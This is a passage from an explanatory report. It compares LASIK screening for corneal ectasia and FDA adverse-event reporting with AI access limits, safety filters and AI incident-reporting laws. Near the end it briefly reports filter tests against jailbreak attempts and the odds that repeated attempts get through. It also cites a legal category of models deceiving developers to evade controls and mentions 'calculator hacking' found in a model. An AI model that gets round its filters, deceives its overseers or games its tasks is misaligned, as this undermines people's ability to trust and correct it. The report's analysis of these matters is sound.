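The next generation of instruments used tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture of both surfaces of the cornea. It shows surgeons whether the back surface bulges and how quickly the cornea thickens away from its thinnest point. Loureiro and colleagues explain that the rate of thickening helps to distinguish a cornea that is naturally thin all over from one that disease has thinned in one place. A widely used index called BAD-D combines several such measurements into one number.

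The cornea's shape may change only after the tissue has begun to weaken, so another instrument, the Corvis ST, tests the tissue's stiffness. It blows a puff of air at the eye and films the cornea as it bends. The tomographic and biomechanical index (TBI) uses machine learning to combine data from this film with the tomography.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Laser-Assisted Refractive Surgery*, a review, traces machine learning in this field back to at least 1995, when a neural network classified 183 corneal maps. In 2000, another group used a decision tree to detect keratoconus with a sensitivity of 88.5%. The Pentacam Random Forest Index (PRFI), introduced in 2018, combines the outputs of many decision trees applied to measurements from a tomography scanner. These programs learned from eyes that doctors had already classified, so they are mainly tools for recognising disease, and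 their accuracy at that doesn't establish whether they can predict which eyes will fail after an operation.

### Testing the criteria on known cases

A criterion's sensitivity is the share of susceptible eyes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it lets through. Chan and colleagues measured both in 31 eyes that had developed ectasia and 79 that were still free of it at least five years after LASIK.

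The surgeons who operated had judged the maps of all 31 failed eyes to be normal. Randleman, who worked on the study, and Damien Gatinel, another very experienced surgeon, each graded the same maps without knowing which eyes had failed. Randleman considered 19 of the 31 abnormal, and Gatinel considered 11 abnormal. Since the map can contribute more to the risk score than age does, two surgeons could easily put the same patient in different risk groups.

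With Randleman's grades, the score flagged 21 of the 31 failed eyes as high risk and wrongly flagged 16 of the 79 healthy ones. Refusing surgery at moderate risk or above would have excluded 28 of the failed eyes and 30 of the healthy ones.

Other criteria have also done worse in later tests than in their developers' own tests. *The Role of Pentacam Random Forest Index in Detecting Subclinical Keratoconus* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested PRFI in Beijing. *Comparative Diagnostic Efficacy of Swept-Source OCT and Scheimpflug Imaging* (Herber, Naujokaitis and colleagues, 2026) compared several indices in Dresden. The developers' results for PRFI and TBI in the table come from *Enhanced Diagnostics for Corneal Ectatic Diseases* (Esporcatte, Salomão and colleagues, 2022).

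| Criterion | Developers' sensitivity and specificity | Later sensitivity and specificity | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score of 4 or more | 92%, 94% | 68%, 80% | Chan and colleagues |
| PTA of 40% or more | 97%, 89% | 33%, 86% | Chan and colleagues |
| PRFI | 85%, 97% | 59%, 86% | Liu and colleagues |
| TBI, version 2, above 0.43 | 84%, 90% | 62%, 88% | Herber and colleagues |

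The later tests were not fully independent. Randleman took part in Chan's study, and Renato Ambrósio, who helped to develop TBI, took part in Herber's. Part of the decline probably occurred because a threshold that fits one group of eyes well usually fits the next group less well. Chan's result is also imprecise, since only 12 of the failed eyes had the normal maps that PTA requires. PTA flagged four of them. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%, but 97% is well outside that range.

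Chan's group had only the planned thickness of each flap, and a flap thicker than planned would raise PTA. This is unlikely to explain the measure's failures, because in six of the eight eyes it missed, the flap would have had to be at least 30 microns thicker than planned for PTA to reach 40%.

SCORE, an index developed by two of the study's researchers, Gatinel and Alain Saad, performed best in Chan's study. It flagged 20 of the 31 failed eyes and none of the 79 healthy ones. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 79 eyes is still compatible with wrongly flagging almost 4% of healthy eyes, and Herber's group later found that a version of SCORE on a different scanner wrongly flagged about 5%.

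### What counts as a susceptible eye

Researchers rarely have good scans of eyes taken before ectasia developed. Liu and Herber instead took patients with obvious keratoconus in one eye and tested the other, which still had a normal map. An international panel agreed in 2015 that true keratoconus never affects only one eye, so the normal-looking eye should have the disease in an early form.

PRFI missed 30 of these 73 eyes (41%) in Liu's study. That may overstate its miss rate, because Esporcatte's group points out that some patients may have damaged only one cornea, for example by rubbing it, and PRFI would then be right to classify the other eye as healthy. In an earlier test on eyes that had developed ectasia after LASIK, PRFI identified 80% from scans taken before surgery, compared with 55% for BAD-D. But the group that created PRFI produced those results, and the table above suggests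 the detection rate would be lower elsewhere.

Better software may not help much more. *Enhancing corneal ectasia susceptibility detection* (Lopes, Belin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version of BAD-D, trained on scans from 26 centres. It detected 73% of the normal-looking eyes in the test sample and wrongly flagged 11% of healthy ones, an improvement on version 3. Lopes and colleagues note that models built for different scanners have reached about the same ceiling, and suggest that tomography may have little more to reveal.

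Some eyes fail without any warning that current methods can detect, including nine of the 42 failed eyes in the series described earlier. One of Chan's patients was a 26-year-old woman whose left eye passed the risk score, PTA and SCORE. She did not rub her eyes and had no family history of keratoconus, but she had ectasia in both eyes four years after LASIK.

A study at the Moran Eye Center in Utah gives a rough estimate of how common such cases are among everyone treated, which failed eyes alone can't show. Moshirfar, Smedley and colleagues (2013), in *Rate of ectasia and incidence of irregular topography*, reviewed 1,992 eyes that had LASIK there between March 2007 and January 2009, with about four years of follow-up. Five eyes developed ectasia, and four of them turned out to have had suspicious maps before surgery. The fifth belonged to a 30-year-old man whose vision began to blur 20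 months after the operation. He would have qualified for surgery under even the most conservative screening advice.

### Thin corneas

Many surgeons used to refuse anyone with a cornea thinner than 500 microns. The 2025 label sets a minimum thickness for the bed that remains after surgery rather than for the cornea beforehand, so a person with a thin cornea may still qualify for a small correction.

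Loureiro and colleagues argue in their November 2026 review that corneal thickness alone is a poor reason to refuse someone surgery. In one study they cite, more than 1,000 eyes with corneas between 450 and 500 microns thick had LASIK without a case of ectasia when the corneal map was normal and the surgeon had planned the operation properly. A thick cornea doesn't guarantee safety either. Among 6,619 eyes that had SMILE, an operation that removes a thin disc of tissue through a small cut, ten developed ectasia, and nine of those had corneas at least 500 microns thick before surgery.

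However, eyes that fail do tend to have thinner corneas. In Chan's study, their corneas averaged 524 microns, against 561 for the healthy eyes. Both findings can be true if thickness is mostly a marker of something else. Some people inherit thin, sound corneas, while others have thin corneas because keratoconus has started. A study that mixes the two groups will find that thin corneas fail more often, even if the inherited kind is no more likely to fail than a thick one. Randleman's own analysis for the 2008 score did not find that thickness predicted ectasia independently of the other variables, but he still assigned it as many as four points.

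The reassuring studies are too small to show whether thin corneas raise the risk of ectasia. Ophthalmology Times' *LASIK on thin corneas?* reports that Optical Express found no ectasia among 2,181 thin-cornea eyes (1,479 patients) after 12 to 24 months. At the chain's overall rate of 0.079% of patients, we would expect about 1.2 of these patients ever to develop it, and at most about 0.5 to do so within two years, given the exponential onset used earlier. Finding no cases was therefore likely even if thin corneas carried twice the usual risk.

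The newer indices still have this problem because many of their components depend on corneal thickness. PTA divides by it, BAD-D includes it in several forms, and a thin cornea bends more easily in air-puff tests. An inherited thin cornea can count against a patient several times in the same calculation. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether this reflects a real weakness or just repeated counting of a harmless trait.

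### How many healthy eyes a criterion turns away

When a harm is rare, even an accurate criterion excludes far more healthy people than susceptible ones. Suppose that 100,000 eyes are screened and that 100 of them would develop ectasia after surgery. Suppose also that the criterion has a sensitivity of 59%, as Liu found for PRFI, and an assumed specificity of 95%.

- Of the 100 susceptible eyes, the criterion catches 59 and misses 41.
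- Of the 99,900 healthy eyes, it refuses 5%, which is about 5,000.

Only one in 86 of the refused eyes would have developed ectasia. Among the eyes that have surgery, the rate of ectasia falls from 0.1% to 0.043%, so screening prevents more than half of the cases.

The assumed specificity is higher than the 86% Liu measured for PRFI. It is close to the 95% Herber measured for SCORE at the published threshold, where sensitivity was 58%. The table shows the results with other measured values. The last two rows use thresholds that Herber's group chose to balance false positives against false negatives.

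| Accuracy | Susceptible eyes caught | Susceptible eyes missed | Healthy eyes refused | Healthy eyes refused per eye caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity 59%, assumed specificity 95% | 59 | 41 | 5,000 | 85 |
| PRFI in Liu's study (59%, 86%) | 59 | 41 | 13,800 | 234 |
| SCORE in Herber's study (75%, 85%) | 75 | 25 | 14,900 | 199 |
| TBI in Herber's study (77%, 81%) | 77 | 23 | 18,700 | 243 |

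Adding a second test can reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If two tests with the assumed accuracy made their mistakes independently, refusing only the eyes that failed both would catch 35 susceptible eyes and turn away 250 healthy ones. Refusing the eyes that failed either test would catch 83 susceptible eyes and turn away about 9,700 healthy ones. The real gain would be smaller, because tests that both use thickness tend to make the same mistakes.

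Whether preventing one case of ectasia justifies 85 refusals depends on how much refusal harms patients. A cautious threshold is reasonable because LASIK is elective and most people who are refused it can go on wearing glasses, whereas ectasia can end in a transplant. But Liu and colleagues point out that a false alarm can also lead to further tests, expense and worry. The argument for caution is weaker when there are 234 refusals for each case prevented.

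### Why refusing patients removes the evidence

Once surgeons adopt a criterion, they cannot observe what would have happened to the people it excludes. In the example of 100,000 eyes, they would eventually learn of the 41 failures among the eyes they operated on, but they could not tell which of the 5,059 or so refused eyes were the 59 susceptible ones. A useless rule that refused the same number at random would leave about 95 failures instead of 41, but a clinic could recognise the difference only if it knew the failure rate without the rule.

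The same gap makes it hard to judge the 250-micron limit. Only one of the 31 failed eyes in Chan's series had a predicted bed thinner than that, so the rule would have prevented one failure. The limit may still matter, because surgeons had been refusing to go below it for years, so nearly all the eyes they treated, and therefore nearly all that failed, were above it.

The Moran study is valuable because surgeons operated on eyes that screening should have excluded. When Moshirfar and colleagues reread the maps, they found 69 such eyes, with patterns suggesting early keratoconus. Four of them (5.8%) developed ectasia, compared with about 0.05% of the rest. The risk was therefore more than a hundred times as high in eyes with suspicious maps, yet 65 of the 69 had no ectasia over about four years. If the surgeons had followed the rule strictly, nobody would have learned that those 65 eyes could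 go that long after surgery without ectasia. Some may have developed it later, and the researchers knew which eyes had ectasia when they reread the maps, which could have influenced their judgement.

Liu's group also had data on 283 eyes that surgeons treated despite a suspicious BAD-D result. The study included only those that had stayed stable for at least two years, so it cannot show how many suspicious eyes fail. The finding that BAD-D wrongly flags 44% of healthy eyes also depends partly on how the researchers assembled the comparison group, which combined the 283 suspicious eyes with 363 that had normal scans.

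Surgeons' decisions about whom to refuse often differ from what risk scores indicate. *Evaluating the Ectasia Risk Score System in Cancelled Laser In Situ Keratomileusis* (Mohamadpour, Khorrami-Nejad and colleagues, 2020) examines 194 eyes that a surgeon in Tehran refused to operate on. The risk score rated 86 of them, or 44%, as low or moderate risk. The surgeon's main reason for refusing those 86 was that the prescription had changed in the past year, which the score doesn't take into account. Because none of these eyes had the operation, the records can't show whether the refusals prevented some cases of ectasia or only denied surgery to people with healthy eyes.

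A trial that operated on suspicious eyes would show whether the exclusion criteria work, but it would be hard to justify to the patients. It is more acceptable to keep examining people who were refused surgery. The refusal was right if they develop keratoconus, and it may still have been right if they don't, because surgery could have caused the eye to fail.

### Restrictions on who may use AI, and for what

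AI companies and lawmakers also bar some people from using AI products and prohibit some uses. The ophthalmologists above don't compare these restrictions to LASIK's exclusion criteria, and the comparison fits some restrictions better than others.

A prohibited use resembles a contraindication that applies to the task instead of the person. Since February 2025, for example, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer the emotions of employees at work, except for medical or safety reasons. No measurement taken in advance can screen for such a use, and the seller of a general-purpose model may have no way of knowing that a customer has built a banned system with it.

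The Act's instructions for use are closer to the label on a laser. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for sorting job applicants, the Act requires the provider to state the intended purpose, the accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm. A provider could also list the groups or languages for which it has no evidence, as the laser's label does for glaucoma. But the surgeon who reads a laser's label has years of training, and an employer using a hiring system may have nobody who can judge whether the instructions apply.

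Age checks and vetted access do examine the user. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software that estimates from an account's behaviour whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings. Adults it misclassifies can prove their age. In February the company introduced a programme that gives people who verify their identity fuller access to its models for cybersecurity work, because attackers can use the same skills as defenders.

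| | Screening for LASIK | Age check | Vetted access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines | The surgeon or clinic that would operate | The company's software, sometimes followed by an identity check | The company, using information from the applicant |
| What they measure | Shape, thickness and stiffness of the cornea | Behaviour, a photograph or a document | Identity, and sometimes employer and purpose |
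| Where a refused person can go | Glasses, contact lenses, another operation or another clinic | Another chatbot or an adult's account | Another company's model, or one to download |

In all three cases, the examiner usually earns more by saying yes, but the base rates are very different. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are under 18, and that an age check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among a million users, it would restrict 90,000 minors, miss 10,000 and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. Two out of three restrictions would be right, compared with one in 86 in the corneal example. Wrongly restricted adults can also correct the mistake by showing a document, but no document can prove that a patient's cornea will remain stable after surgery.

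Dangerous requests are much rarer than minors. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of filters that screen users' requests and its model's answers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. This false-alarm rate is much lower than the 5% to 19% in the corneal examples above. But if one request in 100,000 were such an attempt, 100 million requests would include 1,000 attempts. The filters would stop about 956 of them, miss 44 and refuse about 380,000 harmless requests, or roughly 400 for each attempt stopped.

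A person who is refused can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of getting through, 16 attempts would give a better than even chance of success. Attempts are not independent, however, and someone who learns from each refusal may have a better chance than this. A LASIK patient who is refused can look for a more willing surgeon, but cannot change the shape of their cornea to pass a scan.

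A more basic weakness of vetted access is that an identity check establishes who someone is, while the danger depends on what that person intends to do or on who later gets hold of the account. Identity checks still help, because they make it harder to return under a new name after a ban and give investigators somebody to question. Like a surgeon's licence, they make people accountable, but they don't detect risk in advance as an eye scan can.

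What a refused person does next affects how much harm the refusal prevents. The FDA summary lists glasses, contact lenses and several operations as alternatives to LASIK, and surgeons seem to direct people with higher-risk eyes towards some of them. *Incremental contribution of Corvis ST dynamic biomechanical parameters*, an analysis of clinical records, reports a median TBI of 0.31 in patients who had LASIK, 0.46 in those who had laser surgery without a flap, and 0.45 in those who received an implanted lens, which leaves the cornea's thickness almost untouched. The alternative is often safer for the refused patient than LASIK. If one chatbot restricts a teenager, however, the teenager may move to one with no age check, and a would-be attacker can download a model that has no filters. If half of the people whom a company rightly refuses get the same help elsewhere, its check prevents only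 half as much harm as its sensitivity suggests.

AI companies can test their exclusion criteria in ways that surgeons can't. If a company keeps refused requests, experts can read a random sample to estimate how many were harmless. Engineers can also give a refused request to a model without filters, inside a closed system, to see what it would have answered. Surgeons have no equivalent way to test what would have happened to a patient they turned away. Experts could judge whether the model's answer was dangerous, but they couldn't learn from the company's records whether anyone would have acted on it or what happened to users who went elsewhere.

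## Collecting reports of harm from clinics, companies and users

Screening misses some susceptible eyes, so the regulator needs reports of the injuries that follow. In the United States, clinics and laser manufacturers must report them, while patients and individual doctors may do so voluntarily. The deadlines are short, but an injury reaches the public record only if the people who see it connect it with the laser and accept that the reporting rule applies to them.

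### From a clinic to the public database

Suppose a patient has LASIK at an outpatient surgical centre and develops ectasia three years later. If the centre receives information reasonably suggesting that the laser may have caused or contributed to a serious injury, it must report the injury to the laser's manufacturer within ten working days. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on the Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Regulation* (2009) defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The centre reports an injury to the FDA only if it doesn't know who made the device, but it must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer.

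The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. The regulation, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, covers information "from any source", so a patient's letter can start the 30-day period just as a clinic's report can. Makers of some other devices may report malfunctions together in periodic summaries. The FDA's *Product Classification* lists excimer lasers, the ultraviolet type used in LASIK, as ineligible for this, so each reportable malfunction needs its own report.

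The FDA enters the manufacturers' reports in a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), along with importers' reports, voluntary reports and clinics' reports of deaths. A clinic's report of an injury therefore normally becomes public only if the manufacturer passes it on. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires clinics to send the FDA an annual summary, which gives the agency a second chance to notice a problem. In 2026 the FDA scheduled a combined system, AEMS, to replace MAUDE in May, and by June *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026) described the change as complete. Nearly all the published research used MAUDE.

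If everyone meets the deadlines, the clinic's report reaches the FDA in about six weeks. But that time is counted only from when the centre or the manufacturer learns of the injury. A patient whose sight blurs after three years may go to a local eye doctor instead of the centre that operated, and that doctor may not have to report the injury to anyone. The FDA exempts physicians' offices whose main purpose is to examine, treat or refer patients, and only encourages them to report voluntarily.

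The exemption can also cover the place where the operation happened. Some facilities fit the definitions of both a surgical centre and a physician's office, and the FDA invites facilities that are unsure to contact it. Physicians own 65% of the more than 1,000 US centres that offer laser vision correction, according to *The 25th Anniversary of Laser Vision Correction in the United States* (2021). Many of these owners could plausibly believe that the duty to report didn't apply to them, although ownership alone doesn't make a centre a physician's office.

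A clinic that accepts the duty to report still has to decide which harms count. More than 95% of patients have dry eyes in the first month after LASIK, and the FDA does not want a report of every case. Severe dryness becomes reportable if it lasts beyond six months and suggests permanent damage from the laser, and the rule for glare or double vision is similar. A clinic must also report an unintended error of more than 2 dioptres in the correction, or irregular astigmatism of the cornea.

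The FDA's list doesn't name ectasia, but ectasia produces irregular astigmatism and can lead to a transplant. Most cases should probably qualify, even if a clinic argues that the patient's cornea was weak and the laser worked as intended. The rule requires only that the device may have contributed, and the laser removed the tissue.

### What inspectors found at LASIK centres

In 2006 FDA staff reviewed the complaints about LASIK and counted 140, but accounts differ on what that number covers. Ophthalmology Times' *The truth about LASIK* describes 140 adverse event reports, both mandatory ones from manufacturers and clinics and voluntary ones from individuals. CRSToday, relying on an agency official, describes 140 letters of complaint from patients between 1998 and 2006. Medical Device Daily wrote in 2008 that the FDA had received 140 reports "over the past decade". The period was most likely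 1998 to 2006, because it ends with the review and two more years of complaints would very likely have raised the total. It is less clear whether the number includes all the LASIK reports in MAUDE.

Three years later the agency inspected LASIK centres to see whether they were reporting. In October 2009 the FDA announced warning letters to 17 of them for inadequate reporting systems. According to The Silver Sheet's *New tactic*, the letters cited failures to develop, maintain and implement written procedures for reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *3 agencies to assess problems with Lasik* reported that many of the inspected centres had no system for collecting patients' complaints and passing them on. Such a centre could not reliably tell whether it had injuries to report.

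The FDA sent these letters to centres where it had found a fault, so 17 out of 17 is not a failure rate for the industry. Inspectors found no problems with how these centres used their lasers, and the agency closed the cases after verifying that the centres had corrected their systems. Tim Ulatowski, who ran the compliance office for medical devices, said that without reports from clinics "the whole system breaks down, or is at least in jeopardy".

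The FDA later sent another letter, *LCA Vision Inc/Lasik Plus Vision Center* (2010), telling a company in Cincinnati that it counted as a user facility and had to report harm. An investigator had spent seven days there the previous summer. In September 2011 the agency wrote to eye doctors generally, but that letter was about advertisements that left out the risks.

Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER* summarises an April 2012 letter to the LasikPlus centre in Atlanta about a single patient. In April 2011 the centre filled in an incident form for a patient who had lost more than two lines on the eye chart, even with the best glasses. It decided not to tell the manufacturer because it attributed the loss to the patient's response to care after the operation, not to the laser. The FDA considered the injury serious and the explanation inadequate. Unlike the centres with no procedures, this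 one had recorded the harm, but it still didn't report it. A clinic that blames the patient's healing for a loss of vision within months could just as easily blame the patient's cornea for ectasia after three years.

### Estimating how many cases went unreported

To estimate the shortfall roughly, we need the number of eyes treated and the rate of ectasia. 10Q Detective's *Future Blurry for LASIK Providers* (2008), a post on an investors' blog, puts US laser procedures from 1998 to 2006 at 7 to 8 million. The source is weak, but its figure is consistent with the research firm Market Scope's count of more than 11 million LASIK procedures by 2011, which Extrapolations' *Refractive Surgery* quotes second-hand.

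The best single source for the rate of ectasia is the Optical Express study used earlier. Ophthalmology Times' *Quantifying ectasia risk after LASIK* reports ectasia in 199 of 361,848 eyes, or 0.055%. At that rate, 7.5 million eyes would produce about 4,100 cases. About 62% of these would have appeared by the end of 2006 if the operations were spread evenly over the nine years and onset followed the exponential distribution assumed earlier. The table compares the cases expected by then with the 140 reports and repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest published rates.

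| Rate of ectasia per eye | Cases eventually | Cases by the end of 2006 | 140 reports as a share of those cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 1,500 | 940 | 15% |
| 0.055% | 4,100 | 2,600 | 5% |
| 0.6% | 45,000 | 28,000 | 0.5% |

The true share must be lower than the figures in the last column, because the 140 reports covered every kind of harm. Patients at the 2008 hearing spoke mostly of pain and distorted vision, and few of the reports may have been about ectasia.

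This estimate is rough. The 7 to 8 million procedures include some laser surgery without a flap, which causes ectasia less often. Optical Express treated its patients in Europe between 2007 and 2011, when screening was better than in the early American years, and it could not count cases among patients who never came back. Both suggest that the American total was higher. Some cases belonged to physicians' offices with no duty to report, so not every missing report broke a rule. The largest doubt is whether the 140 reports were only patients' letters, in which case manufacturers' reports would add to the total. But even ten times as many reports, covering all harms, would be fewer than the estimated 2,600 cases of ectasia alone.

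Harm still seems to be underreported. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), a commercial tally of the FDA's open data, counts 380 reports about excimer lasers between July 2024 and June 2026, with data for the last month still missing. *Outcomes of Refractive Surgery Consultations at an Academic Center* puts US refractive surgery at about 650,000 procedures a year. If each procedure is one eye treated by laser, about 700 new cases of ectasia should appear every two years, or perhaps 600 after allowing for a recent fall in the number of operations. The 380 reports cover all kinds of harm, but there are fewer of them than expected cases of ectasia alone.

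Ectasia isn't among the 15 most common patient problems in the reports, and the fifteenth has only ten mentions. Some cases of ectasia may be filed under "visual impairment", which has 95 mentions, or among the 89 mentions for which the person filing found no suitable code. An analyst who searched the codes for ectasia would miss those cases.

### What a count can show without a denominator

The expected number of reports, R, depends on three quantities:

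R = N × p × q

Here N is the number of eyes treated, p the chance that an eye suffers a harm, and q the chance that somebody reports it. Medical Device Daily divided the 140 reports by the number of patients and got less than one complaint per 10,000. This complaint rate would equal the rate of harm only if q were 1. With 7.5 million eyes, 140 reports are compatible with harm to 0.002% of eyes if people report every case, and to 0.19% if they report one case in a hundred. Knowing N narrows the possible values of p and q but isn't enough to determine either.

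Trends have the same problem. The 380 recent reports are a 56% increase from the 244 in the previous two years, and reports of injuries rose from 202 to 319. Meanwhile the number of operations fell. Eyewire cites a 52% drop in US laser procedures since 2022, although the figure comes from Staar, which sells an implanted lens that competes with laser surgery. If that decline was steady, reports per operation more than doubled. The lasers might have become more dangerous, or one manufacturer might have started to forward complaints that it used to keep. Some of the reports may also concern operations from many years ago, in which case the recent number of operations is the wrong denominator.

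Reports are more useful for finding out what kinds of problems occur. Twenty-one of the recent ones mention a gas or air leak, and an engineer can investigate a leak without knowing how many operations went well. Analysts can also compare the mix of problems reported for each device. If a problem appears in 12% of the reports about one laser and 2% of those about its competitors, the proportional reporting ratio is 6, which is worth investigating even though nobody knows how often any of the lasers was used. This works if clinics are about equally likely to report that problem for each laser. It would not have revealed ectasia, because every LASIK laser removes tissue from the same part of the eye, so no laser would have stood out from the others.

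Comparisons of this kind have produced information about other eye devices that surgeons could use straight away. In NewYork-Presbyterian's *Mining the MAUDE Database to Reduce Ophthalmologic Surgery Complications*, Sarah Van Tassel and Kyle Kovacs describe 2,534 reports on machines for vitrectomy, an operation inside the back of the eye. The types of fault differed between machines, and one model's trocars, the small tubes through which the surgeon reaches the inside of the eye, were more likely to break.

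Their study of laser-assisted cataract surgery is harder to interpret. Reports rose every year from 2011, peaked at 303 in 2017 and then seemed to decline, even though surgeons were doing more of the operations. Van Tassel and Kovacs suggest that surgeons had learned to avoid the complications. But surgeons may also have grown used to them and stopped sending reports, and researchers can't tell these explanations apart using the database.

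Publicity also affects q. CyPass, a small implant for glaucoma, came off the market in 2018 because it was associated with the loss of cells from the inner surface of the cornea. MAUDE held very few reports of this harm before the withdrawal. Afterwards, doctors reported cases from earlier operations. They had apparently not recognised the complication, or not linked it to the implant, until the withdrawal alerted them. A jump in reports after a news story may therefore not reflect a change in risk. Reports are also scarcest before anyone suspects a harm, which is when regulators need them most.

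### AI-enabled medical devices in the same database

MAUDE also receives reports on medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports for about 950 such devices approved between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety. StarFish Medical, an engineering company, points out in its account of the study that most of the reports were about only two devices.

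A later analysis matched 691 cleared AI devices against the MAUDE database in November 2024. Only 36, about 5%, had any reports. Those 36 accounted for 489 reports, of which 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. The other 655 devices may be safe or little used, or their problems may have gone unreported, and MAUDE doesn't show which.

StarFish gives a reason to expect that even conscientious users will not report a decline in a program's accuracy. A program advertised as finding 85% of cancers is expected to miss 15%, so a radiologist who catches one miss has seen nothing abnormal. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the program's sensitivity falls to 75%, each extra miss looks just like an expected one. A standard statistical test would need the program's answers for about 113 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If six in every 1,000 people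 screened have cancer, that would take about 19,000 screenings and a way to find out later which of the people the program cleared had cancer.

An AI device can therefore harm many patients without producing an event that anyone would think to report. Ectasia is easier to report because a doctor who examines the eye can at least see that something has gone wrong.

### What AI developers must report

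Most AI products are not medical devices, and newer laws govern how their failures are reported. The table shows the position under three of these laws in December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 at the earliest in practice |
| Who reports | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Developers of such models with revenue over $500 million | Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk |
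| Reports go to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | 15 days after becoming aware of it, or 10 for a death |
| Would a slow, scattered harm qualify? | Almost never | Almost never | Yes, if someone links a serious case to the system |

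SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

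The words "single incident" exclude most slow harms. Suppose a companion chatbot reinforces the delusions of 5,000 users over three years, and 100 of them are hospitalized. Each case arose in separate conversations, and the chatbot did none of the listed things, so its developer would not have to report any of them. By the same test, the estimated 4,100 cases of ectasia would count as separate events, each far below the threshold.

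New York's law, as amended in 2026, follows California's definitions closely, so its much shorter deadline of 72 hours applies to the same narrow set of events. The 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Like the LASIK centres, developers have no deadline for noticing a harm.

The reports California collects are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Secrecy may make developers more candid about security failures, but outside researchers won't be able to search the reports as Van Tassel and Kovacs searched MAUDE.

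Another Californian law, SB 243, comes closer to capturing scattered harms. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This figure counts companies' responses rather than harms, and the law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. A rise in referrals could mean more users, more people in distress or a more sensitive filter.

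The European duty has the lowest threshold, since serious harm to one person's health is enough to trigger it. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case by the deadline. Organisations that use the system must tell the provider about serious incidents they find, much as a clinic tells the manufacturer of its laser.

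A slow harm could qualify under these terms, but someone would still have to recognise it. Suppose software for sorting job applications rejects older applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones. That could breach equality law, but no rejected applicant can see the pattern, and an employer that hires ten people a year has too few cases to detect it. Only the provider, which has data from many employers, could detect it.

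The European duty in Article 73 formally applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that define those systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the duty covers almost no systems. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk class, but Article 55 of the Act, in force since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

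### Public databases of AI incidents

Volunteers and international bodies also collect reports. The AI Incident Database, open since 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group the published accounts of each event under one entry. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

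That increase is as hard to interpret as the one for excimer lasers. More people were using AI in 2024, and journalists were more interested in its failures. Entries also vary in scale, and may describe a single false arrest or a fault that affected thousands of people.

The databases depend heavily on the press, so they overrepresent newsworthy harms. A deepfake of a politician or a chatbot's part in a suicide has an identifiable victim and often leads to a lawsuit. The calculator hacking that OpenAI found in GPT-5.4 involved no identifiable victim or lawsuit, and users are unlikely to have reported it to a newspaper. Failures inside companies are probably underrepresented too, because the customer and the supplier both prefer to settle them quietly. Events in countries with little press coverage may never reach the databases.

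Still, one well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, and a developer can write a test for it before the next release. Seiler's report on three eyes did the same for LASIK by showing that a kind of harm could follow the surgery. But the databases can't show how common a failure is or whether it is rarer in a new model.

AI companies often receive the better evidence of harm first, when users press a feedback button or write to complain. Unlike a surgical centre, the company usually also knows how many people used the product. But no general rule in the United States requires an AI company to report a complaint that its chatbot seriously harmed one person, whereas a laser manufacturer that receives a comparable complaint about an eye injury must report it to the FDA within 30 days.

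## Following people long enough with a registry

Unlike spontaneous reports, a registry records how many people are being followed, so it can be used to estimate how often a harm occurs. But registries differ in whom they enrol, who owns the data, which harms they record, when follow-up ends, and how they count people who never return. A poor choice on any of these can make a harm look rarer than it is.

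### A European registry with no recorded ectasia

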